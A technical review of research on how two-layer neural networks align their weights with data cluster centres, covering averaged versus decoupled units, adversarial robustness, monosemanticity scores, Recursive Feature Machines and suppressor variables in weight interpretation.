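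Li and colleagues conclude from two further comparisons that averaging requires a small learning rate and small initial weights. The heat map can exaggerate the effect of the initial weights. At the largest initial scale they tried, a standard deviation of 0.001, the initial weights would still make up about 40% of each vector's squared length after 100 steps. Even if training had added a perfect average to them, the cells would show about 0.35. The squared cells would then sum to about 0.6, and a reader could detect the leftover initial weights from that sum.

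The optimiser also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that gradient descent learns a linear predictor on a synthetic data set of Gaussian clusters, whereas Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, learns a non-linear predictor closer to the best possible. So a heat map from a network trained with gradient descent may not show what the same network would learn with Adam.

### An activation that favours single centres

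Min and Vidal found a way to get decoupled units from two-class labels by changing the activation function. They replace ReLU(w·x) with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p−1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x, so a unit responds much less to inputs at a wide angle to w.

The direction equation from the two-class section shows how the exponent changes what units learn. Scale the centres to length 1 and put one data point at each. While the weights are small, a unit with a positive readout weight and direction u climbs the function

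G(u) = Σ y_j ReLU(u·μ_j)^p

At a single positive centre, G is 1 for any p. At the average of five, every cosine is 1/√5, so G is 5 × 5^(−p/2). That gives 2.24 for p = 1, exactly 1 for p = 2, and 0.45 for p = 3. Ordinary ReLU units therefore tend towards the average and units with p = 3 tend towards a single centre, while neither direction has an advantage at p = 2. This would explain why Min and Vidal state their conjecture about single centres only for exponents of at least 3.

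In their simulation with p = 3, the units with large contributions pointed at individual centres, and the network was much more robust. Min and Vidal (2025) later proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that training with this type of activation finds an optimally robust classifier on such data, without any attacked inputs in the training set.

Min and Vidal also trained 500 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, so each class contained five kinds of digit. Robustness again increased with p, but the units did not learn individual digits. A network can therefore become more robust without its weight vectors moving to the class's sub-centres. The stable rank of the units' outputs did increase, and they conjecture that this made the network more robust.

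### Perfect accuracy with mixed centres

Ten-class labels don't force units to separate the centres either. Li and colleagues construct a ten-class network whose unit for cluster j has the weight vector μ_j plus the sum of all five centres in its class, so its own centre counts twice and the other four count once. This vector has length √(8d), so the unit's cells are 2/√8 = 0.71 for its own centre, 1/√8 = 0.35 for the other four, and 0 for the opposite class.

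At μ₁, the network's first output is 2d, the other four outputs for positive clusters are d, and the remaining five are 0. The network picks the right cluster by a wide margin, so its accuracy is almost perfect and its loss is almost zero. We can tell it apart from a decoupled network by looking at the heat map, but not from its accuracy or loss.

However, the heat map alone doesn't show how robust the network is, because that also depends on how the network combines its outputs into a two-class prediction. It can go by the largest of the ten outputs, or add up the five positive outputs and subtract the five negative ones. The table gives the shortest distance from a noiseless centre to a point where the prediction changes.

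| Network | Cell for own centre | Cells for the class's other centres | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged units, two-class output | 0.45 | 0.45 | 17.5 |
| Mixed units, outputs summed | 0.71 | 0.35 | 17.5 |
| Mixed units, largest output decides | 0.71 | 0.35 | 27.7 |
| Decoupled units, outputs summed | 1 | 0 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled units, largest output decides | 1 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Decoupled units, outputs squared and then summed | 1 | 0 | 39.2 |

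The fourth row shows that a fairly fragile network can have a perfectly diagonal heat map. An attack starting from μ₁ can lower the response of that cluster's unit by a fraction t and raise the responses of all five negative units by t. The output is then proportional to 1 − t − 5t, which reaches zero at t = 1/6, a distance of √(d/6) from μ₁. Without a threshold, the small responses of the five negative units add up. Squaring the responses makes the small ones negligible, as does choosing the class with the largest output. Li and colleagues' decoupling theorem uses the softmax function, which turns the ten outputs into probabilities and behaves like the largest-output rule when the outputs are far apart.

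### The CIFAR-10 version

Li and colleagues made a second pair of heat maps, this time for photographs. They took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its final layer with a two-layer network of 30 ReLU units. They trained only the new layers, once on the ten original classes and once on two classes, each made by merging five of the originals. Each class's centre was the average output of the last ResNet layer before the new units. The maps resemble the synthetic ones, with blocks for two classes and a nearly diagonal pattern for ten.

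The new units received photographs that the pretrained network had already grouped by class. The experiment therefore tests whether a small network averages existing clusters. It does not test whether an image network trained from the start on two-class labels would form separate clusters that its units then average.

The value of 0.447 doesn't apply here, because these centres need not be at right angles. The features of a standard ResNet18, like raw pixel values, are never negative, so the cosine between two uncentred class averages cannot be negative. If every pair of centres had a cosine of 0.5, an averaged unit would have cells of 0.77 for its own class and 0.65 for the other, and the blocks would be hard to see. If the features were centred and the ten averages evenly spread, the cells would be 0.33 and −0.33. The averages of the two classes would then point in exactly opposite directions,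 as they did for the centred digits.

Each column of the maps also combines three units. In the ten-class network, these three belong together because they contribute to the same output. The two-class network has 15 units for each class and no such groups, so Li and colleagues divided them equally among the five original classes. The column labels in that map therefore come from this division and not from anything the network learned.

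As in the earlier example of two averaged units, this grouping can make units look more blended than they are. Three units that each pointed at a single centre could not fill all five cells, so a block of nearly equal cells shows that at least one unit had not settled on a single centre. But if two of the three units each blended a different pair of centres and the third pointed at the fifth centre, the column would have four cells of 0.41 and one of 0.58, assuming equal lengths and centres at right angles. Plotting all 30 units separately would show which centres each unit blends.

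### Attacks on the trained networks

To measure robustness, Li and colleagues used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly shifts an input in the direction that raises the loss while keeping it within a chosen distance of the original. They compared networks trained on two-class and ten-class labels, using the synthetic data, handwritten digits (split into even and odd for the two-class labels) and CIFAR-10 (with its classes merged as before). On all three datasets, the networks trained on ten-class labels stayed more accurate as this distance grew.

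On the synthetic data, the gap should be much smaller than the theorem suggests. Li and colleagues got a two-class prediction from the ten-class network by summing the outputs for each class (fourth row of the table), instead of using the softmax probabilities from their theorem. For perfectly decoupled units, this lowers the expected failure distance from 39.2 to 22.6, compared with 17.5 for the averaging network.

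For the digits and photographs, they trained whole ResNet18 networks from scratch. The CIFAR-10 heat maps come from different networks, so no photograph network has both a weight plot and a robustness curve. The attack results support the claim that finer labels improve robustness, but not that they do so by separating the centres. The finer labels could have helped in some other way, as the larger exponent did for Min and Vidal's digits.

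An experiment with adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs, is better evidence because the labels stay the same. Li and colleagues trained a wider network of 100 units on the synthetic data with two-class labels and attacks of up to 40, about half the distance between two centres. The network became much more robust and its weights moved towards decoupling, but it remained less robust and less decoupled than the network trained on ten-class labels. If its heat map also combined units in arbitrary groups, the units may have been more decoupled than they looked.

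### Unequal mixtures after one step

A mixture of several directions can have unequal parts. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) prove in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* that one training step moves each unit's weights towards a random combination of cluster directions. They use "cluster" to mean a group of input entries, such as genes that rise and fall together, rather than a group of data points. The entries in a group share a hidden sign of +1 or −1, so N groups produce 2^N clusters of data points, just as four patterns with random signs produced sixteen.

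The coefficients of the combination depend on the unit's initial weights, so different units learn different mixtures. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the initial weights are too small to matter, so all units of a class learn the same mixture. Cornacchia and Massoulié rely on the differences between units. After the step, a unit receives a weighted sum of the hidden signs, and its response is useful only if sign combinations with different labels produce different sums.

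If there are three equally strong groups and the label is the product of their signs, a unit with coefficients in the ratio 4:2:1 receives a different sum for each of the eight sign combinations. Units in this direction with suitable thresholds can therefore reproduce the label. With a ratio of 3:2:1, the combinations (+, −, −) and (−, +, +) both give 0 although their labels differ, so units in that direction cannot separate them with any thresholds. The two units would be hard to tell apart by colour in a heat map, because the first would have cells of 0.87, 0.44 and 0.22 and the second 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27.

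The proof uses polynomial activations and trains the readout weights only after the single first-layer step. Cornacchia and Massoulié also trained both layers of a ReLU network together on the product of three hidden signs. Once the inputs had enough entries, adding more barely changed the number of examples the network needed. That fits the theory, but they did not measure the weight directions, so it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces the same random mixtures.

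## Twenty-five clusters: aligned units that also fire on other clusters

In the ten-cluster network, each unit's weights combined several centres. But even a unit whose weights align entirely with one cluster's centre can respond to inputs from all the other clusters, and a plot of weight directions doesn't show whether it does. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) measured alignment and selective firing separately in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*.

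### The task

The network has to predict a number instead of a class. The data have 25 equally common clusters in 60 dimensions, and the coordinates come in three blocks.

- The first 25 coordinates identify the cluster. In cluster c, coordinate c averages 1 and the other 24 average 0, all with noise of standard deviation 0.125.
- The next 25 are standard normal in every cluster. In cluster c, the target depends only on coordinate 25 + c.
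- The last ten are irrelevant.

Each cluster therefore has a centre μ_c and a predictive direction v_c, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The target is g_c(v_c·x) plus a little noise, where g_c is a quadratic curve in nine clusters, a cubic in seven, a hyperbolic tangent in six and a sine in three. The network never receives cluster labels, so it has to infer the cluster from the first block and then use the corresponding coordinate of the second.

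Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks of 4,096 hidden units on 500,000 examples, with small initial weights.

### Two scores

The specialisation score of a unit is its alignment with the plane spanned by a cluster's centre and predictive direction, for whichever cluster gives the highest value:

S = max over c of √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / ‖w‖

A unit counts as specialised if S is at least 0.9, so at least 81% of its squared length lies in one cluster's plane. A random direction in 60 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.18 with a given plane.

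The monosemanticity score M measures how selectively a unit fires on its own cluster. The term comes from research on language models, where it describes units that respond to a single concept. A unit's activation energy on a cluster is its average squared output on inputs from that cluster. M is the unit's energy on its own cluster divided by the sum of its energies on all 25. A unit that fires only on its own cluster has M = 1, and one that fires equally on all of them has M = 1/25 = 0.04. Unlike S, M takes the bias into account.

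Both scores cover only active units, defined as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total of |a|·‖w‖.

### Four activation functions

GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU units are gated, so each has two weight vectors, a gate and a value. The unit passes the gate's weighted sum through ReLU (in ReGLU) or a smooth variant of it (in SwiGLU), then multiplies the result by the value's weighted sum. A gated unit counts as specialised only if both vectors lie close to the same cluster's plane. The figures are averages over three runs.

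| | Active units | Specialised (share of active) | Mean M of specialised units | Specialised units with M above 0.5 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.654 | 65.7% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.442 | 45.7% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.945 | 95.6% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.665 | 71.8% | 0.005 |

The GELU network has five times the share of specialised units that the ReLU network has, but its specialised units fire less selectively. The ReLU network has more specialised units in total, about 610 compared with 335, because far more of its units are active. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 doubles the ReLU share to 32% but raises the GELU share only to 88%.

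Neither score ranks the networks by accuracy. SwiGLU has the lowest error, although GELU has the largest specialised share and ReGLU the most selective units. (The targets have a variance of about 0.79, so even the ReLU network explains 93% of it.)

To measure how much specialisation would arise by chance, Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the direction of each active unit's weights separately within the first and second blocks, keeping the length of each part. No randomised unit reached 0.9 in 5,000 repetitions for each trained network. Unlike a comparison with the initial weights, this baseline accounts for the possibility that training only moved weight out of the irrelevant coordinates.

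But it doesn't test whether units pair a centre with the matching predictive direction, because a unit that has learned v_c and nothing about μ_c already scores 1. Swapping the first-block parts between units while leaving the second-block parts in place would test this.

### Full alignment, little selectivity

A ReLU unit with no bias and weight vector μ_c + v_c has S = 1, because that vector lies in the plane of cluster c. The product w·x averages 1 on the unit's own cluster and 0 on the others. Its standard deviation is about 1 in both cases, because the predictive coordinate varies equally in every cluster.

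If w·x + b is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the activation energy of the unit is

(m² + s²) Φ(m/s) + m s φ(m/s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. This gives 1.94 on the unit's own cluster and 0.51 on each of the other 24. The own cluster gets nearly four times as much energy as any other, but the others together get 12.2, so

M = 1.94 / (1.94 + 12.2) = 0.14

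With only two clusters, the same unit would score 0.79, so M values aren't comparable between data sets with different numbers of clusters.

The next table repeats the calculation for other mixtures and biases. Every unit in it has S = 1.

| Weight vector | Bias | Cosine with own centre | Active on own cluster | Active on each other cluster | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ + v | 0 | 0.71 | 84% | 50% | 0.14 |
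| μ + v | −1 | 0.71 | 50% | 16% | 0.21 |
| μ + v | −2 | 0.71 | 16% | 2% | 0.35 |
| 4μ + v | 0 | 0.97 | 100% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 4μ + v | −2 | 0.97 | 96% | 4% | 0.94 |
| 4μ + v | −4 | 0.97 | 50% | 0.02% | above 0.99 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.04 |

A negative bias makes a unit more selective, but when w has equal parts of centre and predictive direction, it also stops the unit from firing on most of its own cluster. The bias works much better when the centre has more weight, because it can then fall between the two averages of w·x. But the extra weight also multiplies the noise in the centre coordinate by four.

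ReGLU units can avoid this compromise. A gate along μ_c with a bias of −0.5 opens on practically every input from its own cluster and on about 3 in 100,000 from any other, so the value vector can lie entirely along v_c. This may be why specialised ReGLU units are so selective. A possible reason GELU units are less selective is that GELU(z) is close to z/2 when z is small, so negative inputs give negative outputs instead of zero. If the trained weights and biases are small, a negative bias can't switch the unit off, but Abedsoltan and colleagues don't report these sizes.

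The last row matters most for weight plots. A unit along v_c is at right angles to all 25 centres, so its row would be blank in a heat map of units against centres, even though the unit has learned exactly the coordinate that predicts the target in cluster c. A second heat map, of units against the predictive directions, would show this alignment.

### Firing everywhere can be harmless

A low M doesn't show that the network confuses clusters. In one of their proofs, Abedsoltan and colleagues build a network whose units work in pairs. A simple pair has weight vectors v_c and v_c − μ_c, no biases, and readout weights of +1 and −1. In the proof's version of the data, the first block has no noise, so μ_c·x is exactly 0 on every other cluster. The two units then receive the same input and cancel. On cluster c, μ_c·x is 1, and the pair outputs

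ReLU(v_c·x) − ReLU(v_c·x − 1)

which rises from 0 to 1 as v_c·x does and then stays at 1. Sums of such ramps can approximate any of the curves.

Both units in this pair have S = 1. With 25 clusters, their M scores are only 0.04 and 0.006, yet the pair affects the output only on its own cluster. The second unit fires less on that cluster than on the others. Only the units' combined activity, weighted by the readout weights, has to be selective, and neither S nor M includes those weights.

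### What the early-training theorem covers

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that units specialise early in training. Their theorem assumes infinitely many examples, infinitely small steps, ReLU units without biases, noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and the cubic curve for every cluster. As the initial weights approach zero, almost every unit turns towards the plane of a single cluster before the network's output becomes noticeable. The cluster depends on the unit's initial direction, and each cluster is equally likely. With 25 clusters, 196 units are enough to cover all of them with 99% probability.

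By the direction equation from the two-class case, a unit with direction u climbs or descends the average of y ReLU(u·x). For K clusters with the cubic curve, this average is

−(1/(K√6)) Σ β_c φ(β_c) ρ_c³

where β_c is the cosine of u with the centre μ_c and ρ_c its cosine with v_c. The cube favours one large ρ_c over several smaller ones, as the exponent 3 did for the modified activation function in the ten-cluster case. The factor β_c makes the term zero for a unit with no centre component, so the unit also acquires one. Units settle at cosines of 0.46 with the centre and 0.89 with the predictive direction, apart from signs.

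By symmetry, half of the units settle with a negative centre component. These units are fully specialised, but a heat map against the centres would show −0.46 for their own cluster. In the theorem's setting with 25 clusters, units with a positive component have M = 0.08. Units with a negative component have M = 0.02, which is half the score of a unit that fires equally on every cluster. The theorem therefore explains alignment but not selective firing, as Abedsoltan and colleagues say.

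The theorem depends on the cubic curve. If all clusters had the quadratic curve, the sum would contain φ(β_c)ρ_c² instead, and every mixture of predictive directions without a centre component would do equally well. A linear curve would favour the average of all the predictive directions. Sine and hyperbolic tangent are mostly linear for inputs of this size, and only seven of the 25 clusters have the cubic curve, so the theorem doesn't account for specialisation on the other 18. That specialisation may depend on the biases, the lower noise around the centres or later training. Scores from saved epochs would show when it arises, but the published scores are for one selected checkpoint per run.

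### Directions that overlap

In the first experiment, every centre and predictive direction is a coordinate axis. The second has 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, with 20 coordinates for the centres and 20 for the predictive directions. Fifty directions can't all be at right angles to each other in 20 dimensions. Abedsoltan and colleagues choose centres that are far apart, with a cosine of at most about 0.29 between any two, and draw the predictive directions at random.

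| | Specialised (share of active) | Mean M of specialised units | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 22.2% | 0.969 | 0.030 |
| GELU | 74.6% | 0.660 | 0.027 |
| ReGLU | 75.3% | 0.985 | 0.011 |
| SwiGLU | 39.9% | 0.655 | 0.004 |

So specialisation doesn't depend on the axes, and the randomised baseline is again almost zero. The specialised ReLU units are also much more selective than before, even though there are twice as many clusters. The lower noise around the centres (0.088 instead of 0.125) may help, because it makes a large centre component less harmful. But the dimensions, learning rate and weight decay also changed, so the cause is unclear. A third experiment, with three predictive directions per cluster, gives similar results.

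### Removing the inactive units

To check their definition of active units, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed the inactive units, froze the active ones and retrained only the readout weights and the output bias. In the 25-cluster ReLU network, removing the 217 inactive units raised the test error from 0.054 to 0.085, and retraining brought it back to 0.054. The gated networks' error hardly changed at either stage. In the 50-cluster GELU network, retraining lowered the error from 0.036 to 0.030, still above the full network's 0.027.

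Removing units with only 0.1% of the total importance has a surprisingly large effect on the ReLU network's error, possibly because |a|·‖w‖ ignores the bias. A unit with tiny weights and a large positive bias adds nearly the same constant to every prediction, so adjusting the output bias can compensate for its removal. Removal added about 0.031 to the error on training, validation and test data alike, which is consistent with a constant shift of 0.18 in the predictions.

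The check supports leaving out the inactive units, but it doesn't show that the specialised ones account for the network's performance. In the ReLU network, 84% of the units it keeps are not specialised. A more direct test would be to remove only the specialised units and compare the damage with that from removing equally important unspecialised ones.

### One set of directions for all clusters

Other methods summarise what a model has learned in a single matrix for the whole data set. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use the average gradient outer product:

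A = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(x) shows how the prediction changes with each entry of the input. The directions in which the prediction changes most, averaged over the data, become the leading eigenvectors of the matrix A. Computing A requires the model's gradients but not access to its weights. In one network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, the matrix highlighted the eyes. Replacing the eyes in test images reduced accuracy by 27 points, while replacing the lips reduced it by less than 4.

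Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that A is proportional to WᵀW, the sum of w_j w_jᵀ over the first-layer units. In four tasks on photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97. But the sum doesn't show each unit's direction. Two units along v₁ and v₂ give the same matrix as two equally long units along v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, so WᵀW can't always distinguish specialised units from mixed ones, whereas a plot of the individual units can.

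A Recursive Feature Machine starts by fitting a kernel method, which predicts from the distances between inputs. It then computes A, uses A to stretch the inputs along important directions, fits the kernel method again, and repeats.

Clustered data show the limits of a single matrix. If all clusters share one curve, the true function's gradient in cluster c points along v_c, and averaging over clusters gives a multiple of the projection onto all the predictive coordinates. This matrix weights those coordinates equally and omits the centres. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that, with K clusters and noiseless centres, any prediction from inputs transformed by this matrix has an error of at least (1 − 1/K) times the target's variance, or 96% of it for 25 clusters.

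The centres drop out partly by definition, since without noise the inputs never vary continuously between clusters and the true function has no slope in that direction. A fitted model usually would have a slope there, so the proof also covers matrices with a multiple of the identity added, which keeps the centre coordinates. The machine still fails, because its kernel stays the same when the predictive block is rotated. The number of independent patterns of degree r in K coordinates grows like K^r, but with n examples the kernel can combine only n functions. The error therefore does not vanish as K grows if n is only a fixed power of K, however large that power is.

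For a two-layer ReLU network, on the order of K⁷ examples are enough. At K = 25 that is about six billion, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that we have found the network with the lowest training error within a limit on the weights, and doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. It requires a bounded curve, which excludes the quadratic and the cubic.

The experiments are a more practical comparison, using 20,000 to 500,000 examples. With one or two clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine performs about as well as the networks. As the number of clusters grows to 50, it loses most of its advantage over a kernel that learns no features, and the networks outperform both. Some of the gap may come from tuning, because Abedsoltan and colleagues chose each network's learning rate and weight decay from 18 combinations but set the kernel's width by a fixed rule.

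A hybrid method gives better evidence that a single Recursive Feature Machine lacks information about which cluster each input belongs to. The hybrid groups inputs by which units of a trained ReLU network contributed to the output, then fits a separate machine in each group. It performed much better than a single machine and came close to machines fitted with the true clusters. The network's units therefore carry usable information about the clusters, although the method had to be given the number of clusters.

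The theorem uses the exact matrix, and Abedsoltan and colleagues leave open what happens when it has to be estimated. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate stays within order √(d/n) of its infinite-data version at every iteration. This result is for linear models without clusters, so it doesn't answer the question.

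Recursive Feature Machines don't have to be global either. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) splits the data with a decision tree and fits one machine in each part. In its example, the target depends on three coordinates when x₀ is positive and on three others when it is not. The original machine picks out all seven coordinates together, while the tree splits on x₀ and the machine on each side picks out the right three. Abedsoltan and colleagues didn't include this version in their comparison. With the usual limit of 60,000 examples per part, it would divide 500,000 examples into only 16 parts, fewer than the 25 clusters.

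*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a plain network fails to detect the clusters in a similar regression task, while a network with separate experts and a learned router succeeds. In that task, the targets contain a component that all clusters share, with signs that cancel when averaged over the clusters, so the gradients from different clusters conflict. The 25-cluster task has no such component, so the two results are compatible.

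## Correlated noise: when the best weight vector points away from the centres

In the 25-cluster data, as in most of the synthetic data so far, the noise in one input is independent of the noise in the others. When the noise is correlated, the most accurate weight vector can point well away from the cluster centres, and a network's alignment can fall while its accuracy improves.

### A large weight on an input with no class signal

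Take two classes with centres μ = (1, 0) and −μ = (−1, 0). The noise has variance 1 in each input, and the correlation between the two is 0.9. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x is right with probability

Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw))

where Σ is the noise covariance matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For weights along the centre, the fraction is 1 and the accuracy is 84.1%.

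The fraction is largest when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, here (1, −0.9). The noise in w·x then has variance 1 − 1.62 + 0.81 = 0.19, the fraction is 2.29, and the accuracy is 98.9%. This weight vector is at an angle of 42 degrees to the centre, a cosine of only 0.74.

The second input averages zero in both classes, so it predicts nothing by itself. It gets a large weight because its noise is nearly the same as the first input's, and subtracting it cancels most of that noise. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

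A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the input that separates the classes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with centres at (±1.5, 0) and best weights proportional to (1, 2). The cosine between the weight vector and the centre at (1.5, 0) is 0.447, the same as for a unit that averages five orthogonal centres.

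### Filters and patterns

When a classifier is trained on brain recordings, a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat can get a large weight because it helps remove the heartbeat from other sensors. The weights therefore don't reliably show where a signal arises, although neuroscientists often read them that way. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the direction in which that signal appears in the data.

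The pattern follows from the filter and the data. Subtract the averages, let t = w·x be the extracted signal, and write x = pt + a remainder uncorrelated with t. Taking the covariance of both sides with t gives Cov(x, t) = p Var(t). Since Cov(x, t) is the data covariance matrix Σₓ times w, the pattern is

p = Σₓw / Var(w·x)

In the example, Σₓ includes the spread between the centres as well as the noise, so its diagonal entries are 2 and 1 and its off-diagonal entries are 0.9. Multiplying Σₓ by w = (1, −0.9) gives (2 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (1.19, 0). Dividing this by the variance of w·x, which is also 1.19, gives the pattern (1, 0), which is the centre.

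Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data and a distractor 60%. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to at most 0.76, while the corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the class label did equally well, without any classifier. For least-squares classifiers, the corrected pattern is the same as these covariances up to scale, so a match between the pattern and the class centres adds no information beyond the class averages.

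For other weights the pattern need not be the centre.

| Weight vector | Alignment of weights | Alignment of pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.91 | 84.1% |
| (1, −0.45) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 94.5% |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 1 | 98.9% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.67 | 50% |

The unit in the last row reads only the second input and can't separate the classes, but its pattern has a cosine of 0.67 with the centre. This problem can be much worse when the classes are far apart. Suppose the inputs have 100 entries with independent noise of variance 1, and the centres are at distance 5 from the origin. A random weight vector has a typical cosine of 0.1 with a centre. Multiplying it by the data covariance makes its component along the centre 26 times larger and leaves the rest unchanged, so the resulting pattern has a cosine of about 0.93, and untrained units would look almost fully aligned.

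Multiplying by the noise covariance avoids this inflation and recovers the centre from the best weights, but it requires knowing which class or cluster each input belongs to. Either way, the baseline for a plot of patterns is the patterns computed from the initial weights.

The suppressor's large weight correctly shows that the classifier relies on the second input, since shuffling that input among the examples lowers the accuracy from 98.9% to 77.1%. The weight is still a false positive by the definition Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues use in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), which counts an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. The weights describe what the classifier computes, but the pattern is needed to see where the class signal is. How often this difference matters in practice is hard to estimate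 and may vary a lot between fields, according to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

### Alignment that falls as accuracy rises

Training from small weights can pass through the first and third rows of the table in turn. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) analyses two-layer linear networks, f(x) = aᵀWx, trained with squared error. With infinitely small steps, the first-layer weights change according to

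τ dW/dt = a(Σₓᵧᵀ − aᵀWΣₓ)

where τ sets the speed and Σₓᵧ is the average of label × input, here (1, 0). While the weights are tiny, the second term is negligible and every weight vector moves along the centre direction. Training ends when the two terms balance, which happens when aᵀW is proportional to (1, −0.9).

Solving the equation numerically for one hidden unit, with both layers starting equally small, shows how the two stages overlap. The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.5 while the cosine between the weight vector and the centre is still above 0.98. The error then falls to 0.16 as the weights turn away from the centre.

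ReLU units without biases start the same way. Every input x in the example has an equally likely mirror image −x with the opposite label. Exactly one of the two activates a given unit, and either would push it in the same direction, so the initial push is along the centre whatever the unit's starting direction.

Pixels in images are correlated, so this turn away from the centres is another possible reason for the late drop in alignment in Min and colleagues' digit run. Weight decay reduces the turn. For a linear classifier trained with squared error and a penalty of λ‖w‖², the best weights are proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9). Setting λ = 1 gives the direction in the second row of the table, so the stronger penalty makes the weights look better aligned but the classifier less accurate.

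Theory for non-linear networks on such data is recent. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (2026) explains that most analyses assume equal or nearly equal variance in all directions because a few numbers can then describe the course of training. It studies units with quadratic activations on data with extra variance in a few directions, and finds that an optimiser acting on whole weight matrices learns faster. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) covers inputs whose covariance stays the same when all positions shift together. Earlier work in its framework allowed only one direction to differ from the rest.

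### Equal noise, rescaling and whitening

This problem doesn't arise in the theorems on clusters with equal noise in every direction. Their noise covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, so Σ⁻¹μ points along μ, and the weights can't use one input to cancel the noise in another. If the noise is independent but the variances differ, the best weight vector can still point away from the centre. For example, with variances of 1 and 4 and a centre at (1, 1), the best weights are proportional to (1, 0.25), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the centre.

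Alignment also depends on the units of measurement. For noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, Wilming and colleagues derive best weights proportional to (1, −cs₁/s₂). Recording the second input in units ten times larger divides its values by ten, so the best weights become (1, −9) and the cosine falls to 0.11. In units ten times smaller, the cosine is 0.996. Neither change affects the centres or the best accuracy.

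But gradient descent may not reach these weights equally fast. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, the slowest part of training takes about 80 times as long with the larger units as with the original ones. A plot made after a fixed number of epochs could therefore show high alignment only because the classifier hadn't yet learned to use the second input.

Standardising divides each input by its standard deviation, which removes the dependence on units but leaves the correlation. In the original example, it raises the alignment of the best weights with the centre only from 0.74 to 0.84. Whitening multiplies the input vector by Σ^(−1/2), which also removes the correlation. The best weights then point exactly at the whitened centre.

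But whitening mixes the inputs. The centre (1, 0) moves to (1.94, −1.22), so a plot in the new coordinates no longer shows that the second input carries no class signal. Whitening also requires estimating the covariance, and with few examples it can greatly magnify directions in which the data hardly vary.

The alignment in whitened coordinates can be computed without retraining, as

w·μ / (√(wᵀΣw) √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ))

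It is 0.44 for weights along the centre and 1 for the best weights. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it always rises with this classifier's accuracy, because multiplying it by 2.29 gives the number inside Φ.

### What changes for a ReLU unit

A ReLU unit has to cancel the noise only in the inputs that activate it. In the example, this doesn't change the pattern, because with the best weights the inputs for which w·x = t average (t, 0) for every t. Any threshold therefore selects inputs with the same pattern.

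The choice between the average covariance and a cluster's own covariance matters when the noise varies between clusters. Suppose the noise correlation is 0.9 around the positive centre and −0.9 around the negative one. These correlations cancel, so the average noise covariance is the identity matrix. A unit with weights (1, −0.9) cancels the noise around the positive centre, but multiplying its weights by the average covariance leaves them unchanged, 42 degrees from the centre. Only multiplying by the positive cluster's own covariance recovers the centre's direction.

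In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) therefore compute separate patterns for the inputs that activate a unit and those that don't. When w·x averages zero over the data, the active pattern is proportional to the average of (w·x)x over the active inputs. This only partly helps here because the unit also fires on 29% of the negative class, so its active pattern is still 21 degrees from the centre.

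### From linear classifiers to an image network

Kindermans and colleagues start from a linear example with a signal along (1, 0) and a distractor along (1, 1). The best weights are proportional to (1, −1), at right angles to the distractor. If the distractor's direction changes, the weights must turn to stay at right angles to it, but changing the signal's direction leaves them on the same line unless the signal comes to lie along the distractor. Someone who saw only the weights therefore could not tell the signal's direction.

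To find out whether this happens in real networks, they tested VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each unit, they used a chosen direction to estimate the signal in its input and subtracted that estimate. They then measured how well a linear readout could still predict w·x from what remained, since a good direction leaves little of w·x predictable.

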